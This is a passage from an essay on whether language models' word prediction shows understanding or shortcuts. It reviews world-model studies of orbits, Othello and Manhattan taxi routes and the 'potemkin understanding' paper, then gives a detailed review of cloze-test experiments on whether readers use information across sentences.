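A model that had learned this law should need very few examples to start predicting forces. The researchers therefore gave theirs the true force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, trained it briefly on those, and had it fill in the rest. It did so poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and ran an automatic search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One of them was

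F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not even contain the distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times, so the test was not impossible. They concluded that their transformer had learned piecemeal rules of thumb.

Two replies appeared in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the original experiment encoded its data. It cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. By the end of training, the model had learned the bins' positions only roughly. The best linear estimate of position from its tokens had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a model without accurate distances cannot compute a force that depends on distance.

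Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The first network, which worked from the orbit's shape as Kepler did, predicted better than the second, which worked from forces as Newton did.

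This result is awkward for both sides. An ellipse is a true and compact description of an orbit, so fitting one is more than a trick. But the model that predicted better represented the forces less well, and an ellipse can't be used to predict what would happen if another star passed by. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a model of how the world works but not sufficient. They also set an easier problem than the original experiment did, where the suns' masses varied. Their simulated suns all had the same mass, so the force depended on position alone.

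The other reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), criticises the test because training a network on forces changes the network and may destroy what the researcher is looking for. Internò's team left the network unchanged and trained only a simple linear readout of its internal activity. In unfamiliar conditions, the readout's correlation with the true physical quantity could exceed 0.90. After retraining of the kind used in the original experiment, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. When the team repeated the orbit experiment, they found that the retrained network discarded quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. Three of the five formulas in the original study contain a mass and no distance, as one would expect if the same thing had happened there.

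Vafa and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. A researcher may be able to read a quantity out of a network even if the network never uses it. A successful readout shows that the information is present, but showing that the predictions depend on it requires a different kind of experiment.

### Maps that networks use

The best-known experiment of that kind used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), studied a version trained on random legal moves, which contained no strategy to imitate. The researchers could still read the state of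 the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed, which shows that the network was using its representation of the board to make predictions. Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello and reached a more doubtful conclusion. Players can reach the same board by making the same moves in a different order. The team labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained a network on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it then treated two games alike when and only when they had reached the same board. The transformer's score for telling different boards apart was 0.63 if the boards allowed different next moves but only 0.46 if they allowed the same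 ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It seemed to represent only as much of the board as it needed to list the legal moves.

But another result in the same study points the other way. The team trained transformers to identify which player had more discs, which depends on the whole board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves got 96 per cent right, compared with 75 per cent for one that had not.

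A study of taxi routes suggests how both findings can be true. In 2024, Vafa and a different group of colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan. The best of them chose a legal turn 99 per cent of the time, but the street map implied by its routes was incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside that network and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they edited the activity to encode a position next to the destination, the network's next move led there in at least one trial for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test.

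The network failed because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns. On rides much longer than those in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens, another intersection's pattern interferes, and the network outputs a turn that is legal elsewhere but not at the current intersection. This produced an impossible move on 8.5 per cent of rides in one test. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made such moves much less likely.

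Beckmann and colleagues also found that the taxi network has similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. The Othello study had taken this kind of grouping as a sign that its network lacked a proper model of the board. In the taxi network, the grouping exists alongside an accurate map and makes errors less serious, because confusing two such intersections still gives a legal turn.

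A failure on a changed task is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it looks, since even a driver with a perfect map will take wrong turns after misjudging where the car is. It is less clear how much of this applies to language, because a board or a street grid is a small, closed world. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) lists similar findings for chess and, in large language models, for places and dates, but warns that such tasks are too complex to show which features of the prediction problem produced the representations. None of this work shows that a model reading a detective novel keeps a comparable record of the suspects.

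### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Evidence that language models use shortcuts predates Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. They cite a 2019 study in which BERT, an early masked-word model from Google, scored impressively on a test of judging arguments. Its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the examples, so that certain words no longer gave away the right answer.

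Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for a subtler gap, between explaining a concept and using it. They begin with the reason exams work for people. Let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, which sorts possible examples into valid and invalid, and let f* be the correct one. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that people actually have,

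f = f* on S implies f = f* everywhere.

An exam can test understanding with a few keystone questions because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages.

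Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked the models to define each concept, and the models did so correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then counted how often a model that had defined a concept correctly failed to apply it.

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
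| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is doubled so that 1 corresponds to guessing. The editing task is close to a cloze test. For instance, a model might have to fill in a missing section of a haiku so that the result is a valid haiku.

Many web pages define "haiku", so a model can reproduce a definition from memory, but it has to work out how to complete a new haiku. If models rely on shortcuts such as memorization instead of understanding, they should be better at defining haiku than at completing them. However, this gap in performance could have other causes, such as tokens not directly showing syllables or rhymes.

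*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human comparison. Students memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. This objection is serious because the study's framework depends on what people can and cannot get wrong. The post also halves the failure rates for all three tasks, although the study had doubled only the first task's rate. Even with the rates halved, its author doubts that people would do as badly, and counts the result as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

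The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in fewer than 2 per cent. But reasoning did not remove the problem entirely, since o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models graded their own answers to questions they had made up.

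All these models are from 2024 and early 2025, and later results suggest that such failure rates quickly become outdated. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues showed o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro an orbit and ten of its 450 force values, then asked for the rest without saying that the numbers were forces. The answers were mostly poor, although such models can easily recite Newton's law. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models of the Gemini 2.5 generation fell short of perfect accuracy on unfamiliar spatial layouts, even with strong hints.

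*DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of scientific thinking in physics, scores explanations separately from numerical error. The small open model gpt-oss-20b had less than a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5's numerical error but gave worse explanations. On first attempts, GPT-5.4 succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time, its successor GPT-5.5 21.7 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 26.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 solved half the problems when given five attempts. Newer models have since replaced these three.

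### What cloze research can test

Cloze research cannot settle whether text is enough for meaning, because everyone who takes a cloze test already knows what the words refer to. A tester can vary how much of the vase passage a reader sees, but not whether the reader has lived in a world with vases. Even an adult who tried to learn an unknown language from a library without pictures or translations would not be comparable to the octopus, because they would search the text for things they already knew about, such as families, weather and quarrels. A good cloze score would therefore not show that the text alone had been enough, and a bad one would show little because nobody can read as much as a language model does in training.

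The claim about shortcuts is different because it concerns what information produced the right word, which cloze researchers have always had to ask. As with the vase passage, they can find out by hiding the earlier sentences from readers. If readers restore the word just as often, a model's success on the same gap is little evidence that it combined sentences. If readers fail, the gap is a better test of combining sentences, for people and possibly for models. The human result cannot rule out shortcuts that only a model has, such as having memorised the passage, so researchers also have to hide the earlier sentences from the model and see whether its prediction gets worse.

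## The case that cloze tests measure local redundancy

Cloze researchers have hidden earlier sentences from readers, put sentences in random order and moved them into unrelated passages. Scores hardly changed in many of these experiments. One explanation is that readers fill most gaps using local redundancy, which makes a word predictable from the rest of its clause or sentence. A good score would then be little evidence that they had combined information from several sentences. The psychologist John Carroll suggested this in 1972, and *Do Cloze Tests Work?* (Brown, 2002) lists Charles Alderson and Paul Markham among the researchers who later took much the same view.

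### Function words and short contexts

Deleting every nth word (fixed-ratio deletion) removes many function words, such as "the", "of" and "had", because they are the most common words in English. Function words show how the other words in a sentence fit together, and a reader can normally restore one from its own clause, as when using "the pieces" to restore "up" in the vase passage. A reader could therefore get a respectable score without connecting any two sentences. McKamey attributes this argument to the language testers Alderson and Lyle Bachman, who both recommended that testers choose the words to remove.

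Alderson's 1979 article drew on a large experiment reported in *A Study of the Cloze Procedure with Native and Non-native Speakers* (1978). Alderson removed every sixth, eighth, tenth or twelfth word from three texts and gave the tests to 360 adolescent native speakers of English and 360 adult learners. Some words were removed at more than one rate. For example, if both counts start at the same place, removing every sixth word also removes every twelfth. Alderson could therefore compare results for the same gap with five words between it and the next gap, and with eleven. The extra words made no significant difference to either group. Walter MacGinitie had found in 1960 that gaps were harder when every third word was missing, but that it made no difference whether every sixth, twelfth or twenty-fourth word was missing. Alderson concluded that cloze is "essentially sentence-bound", and perhaps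 bound to the clause or phrase.

This conclusion goes well beyond what the comparison shows, which is that readers can cope with more gaps in the surrounding text. Readers had the whole passage, apart from the deleted words, at every deletion rate, so changing the rate hardly changed how much distant text they had. They saw 83 per cent of the words when every sixth was missing and 92 per cent when every twelfth was, and either is probably enough to learn that Ana dropped a vase.

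Several studies that Alderson reviews varied how much context readers had. In 1975, Bartoo gave tenth-graders a cloze test on the last 300 words of a passage. Some saw only those words, while others first read the preceding 300 or 600 words without gaps. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly. In 1967, Coleman and Miller tested every word of 36 passages, each 150 words long, in three ways. They removed every fifth word, removed only a single word, or had readers guess each next word from the text so far, as in Shannon's game. Average scores rose from the beginning of a sentence to its end, but not from the twentieth word of a passage to the last. If earlier sentences had helped readers much, scores should have risen across the passage too.

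Experiments with Shannon's game also support this view. In 1955, Burton and Licklider gave players up to 10,000 letters of preceding text and found that they could guess the next letter almost as well from only the last 32 letters, about six words.

If cloze scores depend on knowing what a passage says, readers who have already seen the complete passage should do much better. Coleman and Miller tested this in 1968 with matched groups, and the group that had read the passage first did not do significantly better, even though it had seen all the answers. However, Taylor and Earl Rankin had both found gains from reading in 1957, and Rankin's test removed content words such as nouns and verbs. This difference would make sense if gaps at function words reduce the benefit of knowing the passage.

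The gaps may also change how people read. Sadeghi, in *Measuring Reading Comprehension*, gave 32 doctoral students and lecturers a textbook passage with every fifth word missing. They described the task as a puzzle or a language game, and most felt that concentrating on the blanks kept them from grasping the overall meaning. When they reread the passage with the words restored, they understood it easily. Readers might fail to use distant text in a cloze test even though they use it in ordinary reading. The gaps can't be the whole explanation, because Bartoo's pupils showed no significant gain from 600 words of text without gaps.

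### Taking out the function words

In *A Note on Cloze as a Measure of Comprehension* (1975), Tuinman, Blanton and Gray tried to separate understanding a text from using its structure. They gave each of 180 seventh-graders one of three versions of a text: the complete text, one without function words, narrowly defined, which was 30 per cent shorter, and one without function words, broadly defined, which was half as long. Some pupils answered 32 multiple-choice questions about their version, and others took a cloze test on it with every fifth word removed. Alderson reports the average scores as a share of the average on the complete text.

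| Version | Questions | Cloze test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% |
| 30 per cent shorter | 87% | 22% |
| 50 per cent shorter | 77% | 25% |

Pupils could still answer most of the questions they would have answered about the complete text, but they could no longer fill the gaps. Tuinman and colleagues concluded that cloze scores depend considerably on a reader's ability to use structural redundancy, whereas answering the questions depends on understanding the content.

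The comparison exaggerates the effect, because taking out the function words also changes which words the test removes. About half of the words in the complete text were function words on the broad definition, so about half of its gaps would be too, while the shortest version has no such gaps. Suppose, with invented figures, that pupils restore 70 per cent of function words and 30 per cent of content words in the complete text, for an average of 50 per cent. In the shortest version they would score 30 per cent, which is 60 per cent of their original score, even if every content word were as easy to restore as before. The actual score fell much further, to 25 per cent of the original, so the function words probably also matter as clues to their neighbours.

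But a reader can depend on these clues and still need an earlier sentence. In "asked who had broken the ___", the words "broken the" show that a breakable thing is missing, but only the earlier sentence about Ana shows which one. Removing "had" and "the" would make this gap harder to fill, but it wouldn't show that readers ignore the earlier sentence.

### Scrambled passages

The best-known experiments on sentence order began with a remark about maze, the multiple-choice variant of cloze. In *On Progress Monitoring, Maze Tests, and Reading Comprehension Assessment*, Shanahan (2015) recalls working at the University of Delaware in the 1970s, when John Guthrie was developing the maze test there. Guthrie told Shanahan's office mate, Aileen Tobin, that he had tried the test with whole passages and with individual sentences and found no difference. Shanahan and Tobin laughed because this made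 no sense to them, but then they wondered whether the same was true of cloze.

The claim that these tests measure local redundancy may not hold for maze tests in general. In Baxter (2011), 225 elementary school pupils did significantly better on intact maze passages than on a test made of sentences drawn at random from three passages.

For cloze, however, Shanahan, Michael Kamil and Tobin found what Guthrie had described. Their 1982 paper, *Cloze as a Measure of Intersentential Comprehension*, reported three experiments that, according to Sadeghi, compared natural passages with scrambled ones and "intruded" ones, which presumably contained sentences from elsewhere. Students did as well on cloze tests when the sentences were in random order as when they were in the right order, but scrambling wreaked what Shanahan calls "havoc" on the summaries they wrote. Cloze scores correlated best with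 multiple-choice questions that students could answer from a single sentence, and less well with questions that required combining information. The researchers judged it unreasonable to use cloze as a test of global comprehension, although Shanahan still thinks it predicts comprehension well enough for most readers.

The summaries rule out two easy explanations for why scrambling the sentences did not lower cloze scores. If students had put the sentences back in order as they read, or if the order had hardly mattered in these passages, their summaries should not have suffered either. But the summaries got worse, so scrambling evidently did interfere with the students' grasp of the whole passage.

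Other scrambling experiments gave mixed results. Scrambling lowered scores in a 1977 experiment by Chihara and colleagues, but a 1970 study by Marshall, reviewed by Alderson, found no difference between connected and scrambled sentences for deaf or hearing children. Mayer, in *The Effect of Intersentential Constraints on Cloze Test Performance*, tested fourth-graders, seventh-graders and adults on stories and expository texts, with the same words missing whether the sentences were in order or scrambled. Order made a significant difference in two of twelve versions. If order had no effect, twelve independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce two or more significant results about 12 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence either way.

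### Henk's objection and Markham's remedy

Scrambling the sentences of a fixed-ratio test can change which words are deleted. If the tester moves a 13-word sentence and then removes every fifth word from the rearranged text, the count shifts in all the sentences after it. The two versions then differ in their gaps as well as their order. Shanahan and colleagues solved this by lengthening or shortening sentences until the number of words in each was a multiple of five, so that the same words were deleted whatever order the sentences were in.

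In a reply published the same year, William Henk objected that this editing probably damaged the links between sentences. If it had already weakened the passage's cohesion, scrambling the sentences would have had less effect, and the editing would partly explain the lack of a difference. The vase passage shows how this could happen. "Her father swept up the pieces and asked who had broken the vase" has 13 words. An editor who needs ten might write "Her father swept up and asked who broke the vase", which removes "the pieces", one of the phrases that tied this sentence to the one about Ana.

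Markham's 1988 study, *The Cloze Procedure and Intersentential Comprehension in College-Level German*, reordered the sentences in two German passages without changing the sentences themselves. Markham removed every eighth word from each passage, then looked for a random-looking sentence order that would keep the same gaps seven to nine words apart. In the new order, no two sentences that had been next to each other still were, and only five gaps in each passage departed from the original spacing, out of 58 in one and 69 in the other. Earlier work by MacGinitie suggested that such small changes in spacing would not affect scores.

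The 124 students came from beginning, intermediate and advanced courses. One group took the passages in order and another took them scrambled. For a third group, Markham placed five randomly chosen sentences from each passage at equal intervals in the other passage, then compared this group's scores on those sentences with the other two groups' scores. The students had 30 minutes, a limit meant to keep them from reconstructing the original order.

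| What students read | Students | Exact-word score | Acceptable-word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage, in order | 41 | 34.0 | 62.5 |
| Whole passage, scrambled | 43 | 31.0 | 59.7 |
| Five sentences in their own passage, in order | 41 | 23.9 | 46.9 |
| The same five in their own passage, scrambled | 43 | 22.6 | 47.0 |
| The same five in an unrelated passage | 40 | 21.5 | 46.1 |

None of the differences between arrangements was significant. Markham called the result for scrambling "decidedly nonsignificant" and concluded that cloze is mainly a sentence-level problem-solving task.

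### How large a loss the null results allow

A result that is not significant does not show that the effect is zero. To see how large it could be, one needs an interval, which Markham did not give but which follows roughly from the published figures. On exact-word scoring, scrambling cost 3.0 points, with F = 2.65 and p = .11. When an experiment compares two conditions, F is the square of the difference divided by its standard error, so

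standard error ≈ 3.0 / √2.65 ≈ 1.84

95 per cent interval ≈ 3.0 ± 2 × 1.84, or −0.7 to 6.7 points

Given these data, scrambling could therefore have raised the score by about a point or lowered it by nearly 7 points, a fifth of the score on the unscrambled passage. The same calculation for acceptable-word scoring gives an interval from −2.9 to 8.5. A loss of several points is well within both intervals, and "decidedly" is too strong for a p-value of .11.

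If the true loss was 3 points, an experiment of this size had about one chance in three of finding it significant. Markham's analysis implies a spread of about 9 points among students of the same level reading the same version. With that much variation, detecting a 3-point loss four times out of five would take about 150 students in each group, and Markham had just over 40 in each.

The choice of students makes a small loss even harder to detect. Half of those who took the whole-passage tests were beginners, who restored only 19.6 per cent of the missing words. Students who restore so few words probably can't follow the story in any order, so scrambling it would barely affect their comprehension. Markham found no sign that order mattered more to the better students, but only 20 students were advanced, and they were split between the two orders.

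The remedy addresses Henk's complaint about the sentences but doesn't settle whether Henk was right. With unaltered sentences, scores fell when the order changed, as Henk would have expected, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

### Sentences alone and in the wrong passage

Even if a much larger experiment found no loss from scrambling, readers might still be using information from other sentences, because scrambling changes the order of the sentences but keeps all of them on the page. A reader who meets "asked who had broken the ___" near the top of a scrambled passage can still find "Ana dropped the vase" further down. Students may be unable to summarise a scrambled story because they can't tell what led to what, but still know that it mentions a vase. Scrambling therefore tests whether readers need the sentences in order, and only partly tests whether they need what the other sentences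 say.

Testing sentences in isolation addresses this objection best because it removes the other sentences. In Kibby's 1980 study, readers scored about 10 to 15 per cent lower on isolated sentences. McKamey lists the same study among those that found no significant difference between scrambled and sequential passages. The two findings are consistent if readers use the content of other sentences without depending much on their order. Baxter's pupils also did worse when their random sentences came from three different passages, which removed most of the related content.

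Some experiments that seem to isolate sentences leave nearby context in place. In a 1974 study that Alderson reviews, Erickson and Hansen cut passages of 60 to 70 words out of longer texts and found that readers did no better when about 75 words of the surrounding text were put back. But a passage of that length usually has several sentences, so readers can still use one sentence to fill a gap in another. The finding limits how far away useful context lies, but it doesn't show whether readers use neighboring sentences.

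Embedding a sentence in an unrelated passage should lower scores more than isolating it, because the reader loses the helpful context and gains a misleading one. If the score barely changed, that would be strong evidence that the sentence alone had been enough. In Markham's experiment, the exact-word score fell from 23.9 to 21.5. The variance figures put the standard error of this difference at about 2.4 points, so an interval of two standard errors on either side runs from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 7.2, which is 30 per cent of the original score. Each student's score is also rather erratic, because five sentences contain few gaps.

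Markham's embedding did not remove all the related content either. The five transplanted sentences came from the same passage, so a student who noticed that they belonged together could have used one to restore a word in another. To prevent this, a researcher would have to take each transplanted sentence from a different source.

Kibby's loss is consistent with Markham's null results. If the loss of 10 to 15 per cent is a share of the score, it would be 3.4 to 5.1 points on Markham's whole passages and 2.4 to 3.6 points on the five sentences. Both ranges are well inside the intervals.

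A drop of this size would still mean that most of an ordinary cloze score comes from the sentence around each gap. It could also hide some gaps that depend heavily on the rest of the passage. Suppose one gap in ten depends on another sentence, and readers restore 60 per cent of these gaps with that sentence and 30 per cent without it. If the other nine gaps are unaffected, the total score falls by just 3 points, which is the difference Markham found and could not distinguish from chance. A language model's average loss hides "vase" in the same way.

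An experiment from 1959 suggests that context affects some gaps more than others. Carroll, Carton and Wilds took ten-word fragments from three texts, removed the fifth word of each, and compared the fragments in their original order with the same fragments in random order. According to Alderson, 26 of the 60 gaps showed a significant difference, and 23 of these were harder in random order. Six of the eight verbs and six of the thirteen nouns became harder, while prepositions and adverbs stayed about the same. The fragments ignored sentence boundaries, so shuffling them also broke up single sentences, and the figures don't show how many gaps depended on a different sentence. Still, the words that became harder were mostly of the kind that the function-word argument would predict.

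Alderson accepted that some gaps can test more than their immediate surroundings; his claim was about cloze tests as a whole. But he found it hard to imagine a single word whose removal would require the reader to make an inference. The culprit's name on the last page of a detective novel is such a word, but deleting every seventh word will seldom remove one like it.

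## The case that cloze tests reach across sentences

John Oller, the linguist who had concluded with Christine Conrad that cloze tests measure general proficiency, also had a theory of why they should. He gave a conference paper called "Expectancy for Successive Elements" in 1971, and in *Language tests at school* (Oller, 1979) he described language skill as a "pragmatic expectancy grammar".

### Expectancy grammar

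On this theory, people who know a language constantly anticipate what comes next as they listen or read. Their expectations draw at once on grammar, what the speaker or writer has already said, and knowledge of the world. "Pragmatic" refers to the connection between language and the situation it is about. At the end of the vase passage, grammar leads a reader to expect a noun after "broken the", the first sentence supplies a candidate, and knowing that vases break when dropped makes it plausible. A reader who is weak in any of these areas should do worse. The tester doesn't have to choose a skill for each gap to test, because ordinary text requires all of them.

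This is close to what Wei and Sutskever say about language models. Wei's list of the tasks hidden inside next-word prediction also runs from grammar to knowledge of the world, and OpenAI's proposal to compare models by their loss resembles Oller's use of a single cloze score for overall proficiency. But Oller argued that people who already understand a language can predict words because they understand it, while Sutskever argues from good prediction to understanding. Oller's claim can be true even if Sutskever's is false. People who know a city well can usually find the station, but someone who finds it may only have followed the signs. The expectations Oller describes also link words to the world the reader lives in, a link that Bender and Koller say a model trained only on text lacks.

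For a time Oller went further and held that one general ability lies behind all language skills. Testers largely rejected this idea, although many kept using cloze tests to measure overall proficiency. Part of the evidence for a general ability was that cloze scores had correlated well with listening scores. Chapelle and Abraham (1990) point out that researchers took this as a sign that both tests measure overall proficiency, when the two might have something more specific in common. Later studies did not consistently find the correlation.

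The theory can be tested without relying on such correlations. If expectations draw on what earlier sentences established, scrambling the sentences should lower readers' cloze scores.

### The 1977 experiment

Chihara tested this prediction in *The Cloze Procedure* (1976), a master's thesis supervised by Oller, and published the experiment with Oller, Weaver and Chavez-Oller in 1977. The researchers made cloze tests from two passages, removing every sixth word from one and every seventh from the other, which left 56 gaps in the first and 48 in the second. They then made a second version of each test with the same gaps but the sentences shuffled. The participants were 41 native English speakers and 201 Japanese adults learning English. Each person took one passage in order and the other scrambled. The researchers varied which passage was scrambled, so a difference in difficulty between the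 passages could not explain the result.

Both groups found the scrambled passages harder. The researchers concluded, in a sentence McKamey quotes, that cloze is "sensitive to discourse constraints ranging across sentences". The difference between the two orders also grew significantly with proficiency for both passages (p < .002 and p < .028).

These p-values don't show how large the drop was. In a study of this size, it did not have to be large. If half of the participants took each passage in each order, there were about 120 people in each condition. Suppose their scores were as spread out as those of Markham's students, which varied by about 9 percentage points within a level. Then

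standard error of the difference ≈ 9 × √(2/120) ≈ 1.2 points

and a drop of about 2.3 points would have been significant. The actual drop may well have been larger. But a true loss of 3 points, the difference that Markham observed and could not distinguish from chance, would be significant about three times in four with groups of 120, compared with about one time in three in Markham's experiment. The two studies could have reached opposite conclusions about the same modest effect.

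There are two possible explanations for why the effect grows with proficiency. One is that proficient readers integrate information across sentences, while weaker readers rely on clues within a single sentence. Douglas, writing about tests for learners of Japanese, summarises research that found this pattern. The other is that weak learners, like Markham's beginners, restored so few words, whatever the order of the sentences, that their scores could not fall much.

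Chihara also compared the cloze scores with scores on other tests. Scores on passages in order correlated best with listening comprehension (0.65), whereas scores on scrambled passages correlated best with grammar (0.80) and vocabulary (0.72). This is more informative than the early correlations between cloze and other tests, because it compares two versions of the same test. It suggests that when the sentences were out of order, readers had to rely on grammar and vocabulary, as Oller's theory would predict. The listening result needs some caution because that correlation has proved unreliable.

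### Order or layout

Markham suggested that the drop might have come from changes in the layout or the spacing of the blanks, which had changed along with the sentence order. Chihara and colleagues had cut each passage into thirds at sentence boundaries, shuffled the sentences by a fixed system and printed them as a numbered list. The normal version was a continuous passage with evenly spaced blanks, while the scrambled version looked like a grammar exercise. Its blanks were unevenly spaced, and sometimes one came at the end of a sentence and another at the start of the next.

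The uneven spacing is the weaker part of this objection. Each sentence kept its own words and gaps, so a blank in a neighbouring sentence could only hurt readers who were trying to use that sentence to fill gaps in this one.

The numbered list is more of a problem, because it may have led people to treat each sentence as a separate question and ignore the others. If so, their scores fell because they stopped using the other sentences, which still supports the idea that those sentences help. This objection undermines only the narrower conclusion that the order of the sentences matters.

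The remaining possibility is that the list confused or discouraged people. That would probably hurt weaker learners at least as much as stronger ones, yet the stronger ones lost more. This evidence is not decisive, because the weaker learners' scores had less room to fall. Printing the passage in its normal order as a numbered list would have been an easy control, but it was missing. If scores on that list had matched those on the continuous passage, the layout could be ruled out as the cause.

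### Supporting studies and missing effects

Cziko found similar results in 1978, again with both native and non-native speakers. Markham's criticism of this study is stronger. Cziko, like Oller in an earlier experiment, shuffled segments of a fixed length regardless of where sentences ended. As in the 1959 experiment with ten-word fragments, this also broke up individual sentences, so a lower score would not show that other sentences had mattered. Long segments reduce this problem, because most sentences in a 50-word segment stay intact.

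In 1990, McKenna and Layton published three experiments that also supported the 1977 conclusion. They compared native speakers' cloze scores on normal and scrambled passages with their scores on a multiple-choice comprehension test. Scrambling alone can show that order affects cloze scores, but researchers need a separate measure of comprehension to find out whether those scores reflect it. Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin had recognised this in 1982, when they reached the opposite conclusion.

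The defenders of cloze also tried to explain why scrambling sentences so often had no effect. Cziko predicted that it would make no difference to texts organized like lists, and Jonz later confirmed this. For example, an encyclopedia entry might give an animal's size, diet and habitat in three sentences that could come in any order. This could explain the result of Shanahan and colleagues, who used encyclopedic text, and would fit Mayer's finding of an order effect in only two of twelve versions. However, scrambling badly damaged the summaries that Shanahan's students wrote, which is hard to explain if their passages were just lists, so the type of text is probably only part of the explanation.

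A further explanation follows from an analysis of how readers narrow down the possibilities for a gap. In McKenna (1979), in *Inferential Aspects of the Cloze Task*, each clue leaves a set of words that would satisfy it, and the reader looks for words that satisfy all the clues:

T = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

where Cᵢ is the set of words that fit clue i and T is the set of acceptable answers. In McKenna's example "His mother named him ___ because she liked monosyllables", one clue leaves the masculine names, another leaves the words of one syllable, and T contains the names that are both.

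Some clues are redundant. In another of McKenna's examples, "He lives in Europe, in the French city of ___", a reader can ignore "in Europe" because every French city is in Europe. Studies by Ramanauskas in 1972 had shown that even poor readers respond to constraints between sentences, but McKenna thought that clues close to the gap often repeat those constraints.

Scores might therefore stay the same in a scrambled passage even if people reading the normal passage had been using its earlier sentences. An unchanged score shows only that readers could do without that context.

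That defends the readers well, but it does little to defend the test, because if a nearby clue is enough, a person who ignores the rest of the passage will restore the same word. The tester can't tell from the answers who paid attention to the whole passage.

### How many gaps depend on other sentences?

In 1985 Chavez-Oller and colleagues reanalyzed the 1977 data to find which gaps caused the effect. This is a better question than whether cloze tests as a whole are sensitive, because a few gaps could account for the whole drop. Kleijn (2018), a Dutch study of readability, lists the reanalysis among studies showing that features of the whole passage affect the difficulty of individual gaps. Chapelle and Abraham cite the reanalysis and the paper by Shanahan and colleagues for the view that some gaps measure a command of grammar and others a command of texts.

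Counting the gaps of each kind is difficult even with 242 participants. With about 120 answers in each order, if roughly half of the people restore a word in the normal passage, that share has to fall by about 13 percentage points in the scrambled one before the difference is significant, so gaps that depend only slightly on other sentences would go unnoticed. Two or three of the 104 gaps would also seem significantly harder in the scrambled passage by chance alone.

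Jonz (1990), in *Another Turn in the Conversation*, avoided this problem by analysing the gaps instead of people's scores. Jonz took eight cloze passages that other researchers had published over the previous 15 years. For each gap, Jonz recorded what kind of word was missing and estimated how much text a reader would need to restore it, using a scheme from Bachman that runs from the clause to the sentence, the wider text and knowledge from outside the text. Jonz concluded that fixed-ratio cloze has "a high level of sensitivity to intersentential ties", and that the knowledge it requires is almost the same from one test to the next.

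Kleijn cites work from 1994 in which Jonz put the average share of gaps that require information from beyond the sentence at 32 per cent, far more than Alderson's description of cloze as sentence-bound would suggest. Kleijn also cites Brown, who found in 1983 that between 56 and 70 per cent of the gaps in standard cloze tests were cohesive items, or words that help tie a text together, such as pronouns, conjunctions and repeated nouns.

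Brown's figure is closer to an upper limit on the gaps that might depend on another sentence, because not every cohesive word does. Jonz's figure is an estimate of the gaps that do. In "Ana washed the vase and then dropped ___", the missing "it" is a cohesive word, but a reader can restore it from that sentence alone. In "Ana dropped the vase. ___ father swept up the pieces", the reader needs the first sentence to know that the answer is "Her" and not "His".

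Even the lower figure depends on an expert's judgement about what readers would need, and experts can disagree. When Jonz reclassified the gaps in a test that Bachman had designed and classified, the results differed significantly from Bachman's.

It is possible to check the estimate roughly against Kibby's experiment, in which scores fell by about 10 to 15 per cent when readers saw each sentence on its own. Suppose that 32 per cent of the gaps depend on other sentences and that these gaps are as easy as the rest when the whole passage is present. The second assumption is reasonable, since Trace (2023), in *The Influence of Passage Cohesion on Cloze Test Item Difficulty*, found no significant difference in difficulty between the two kinds. If r is the share of their usual success that readers keep on the dependent gaps when the other sentences are gone, then

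0.32 × (1 − r) = 0.10 to 0.15

r = 0.69 to 0.53

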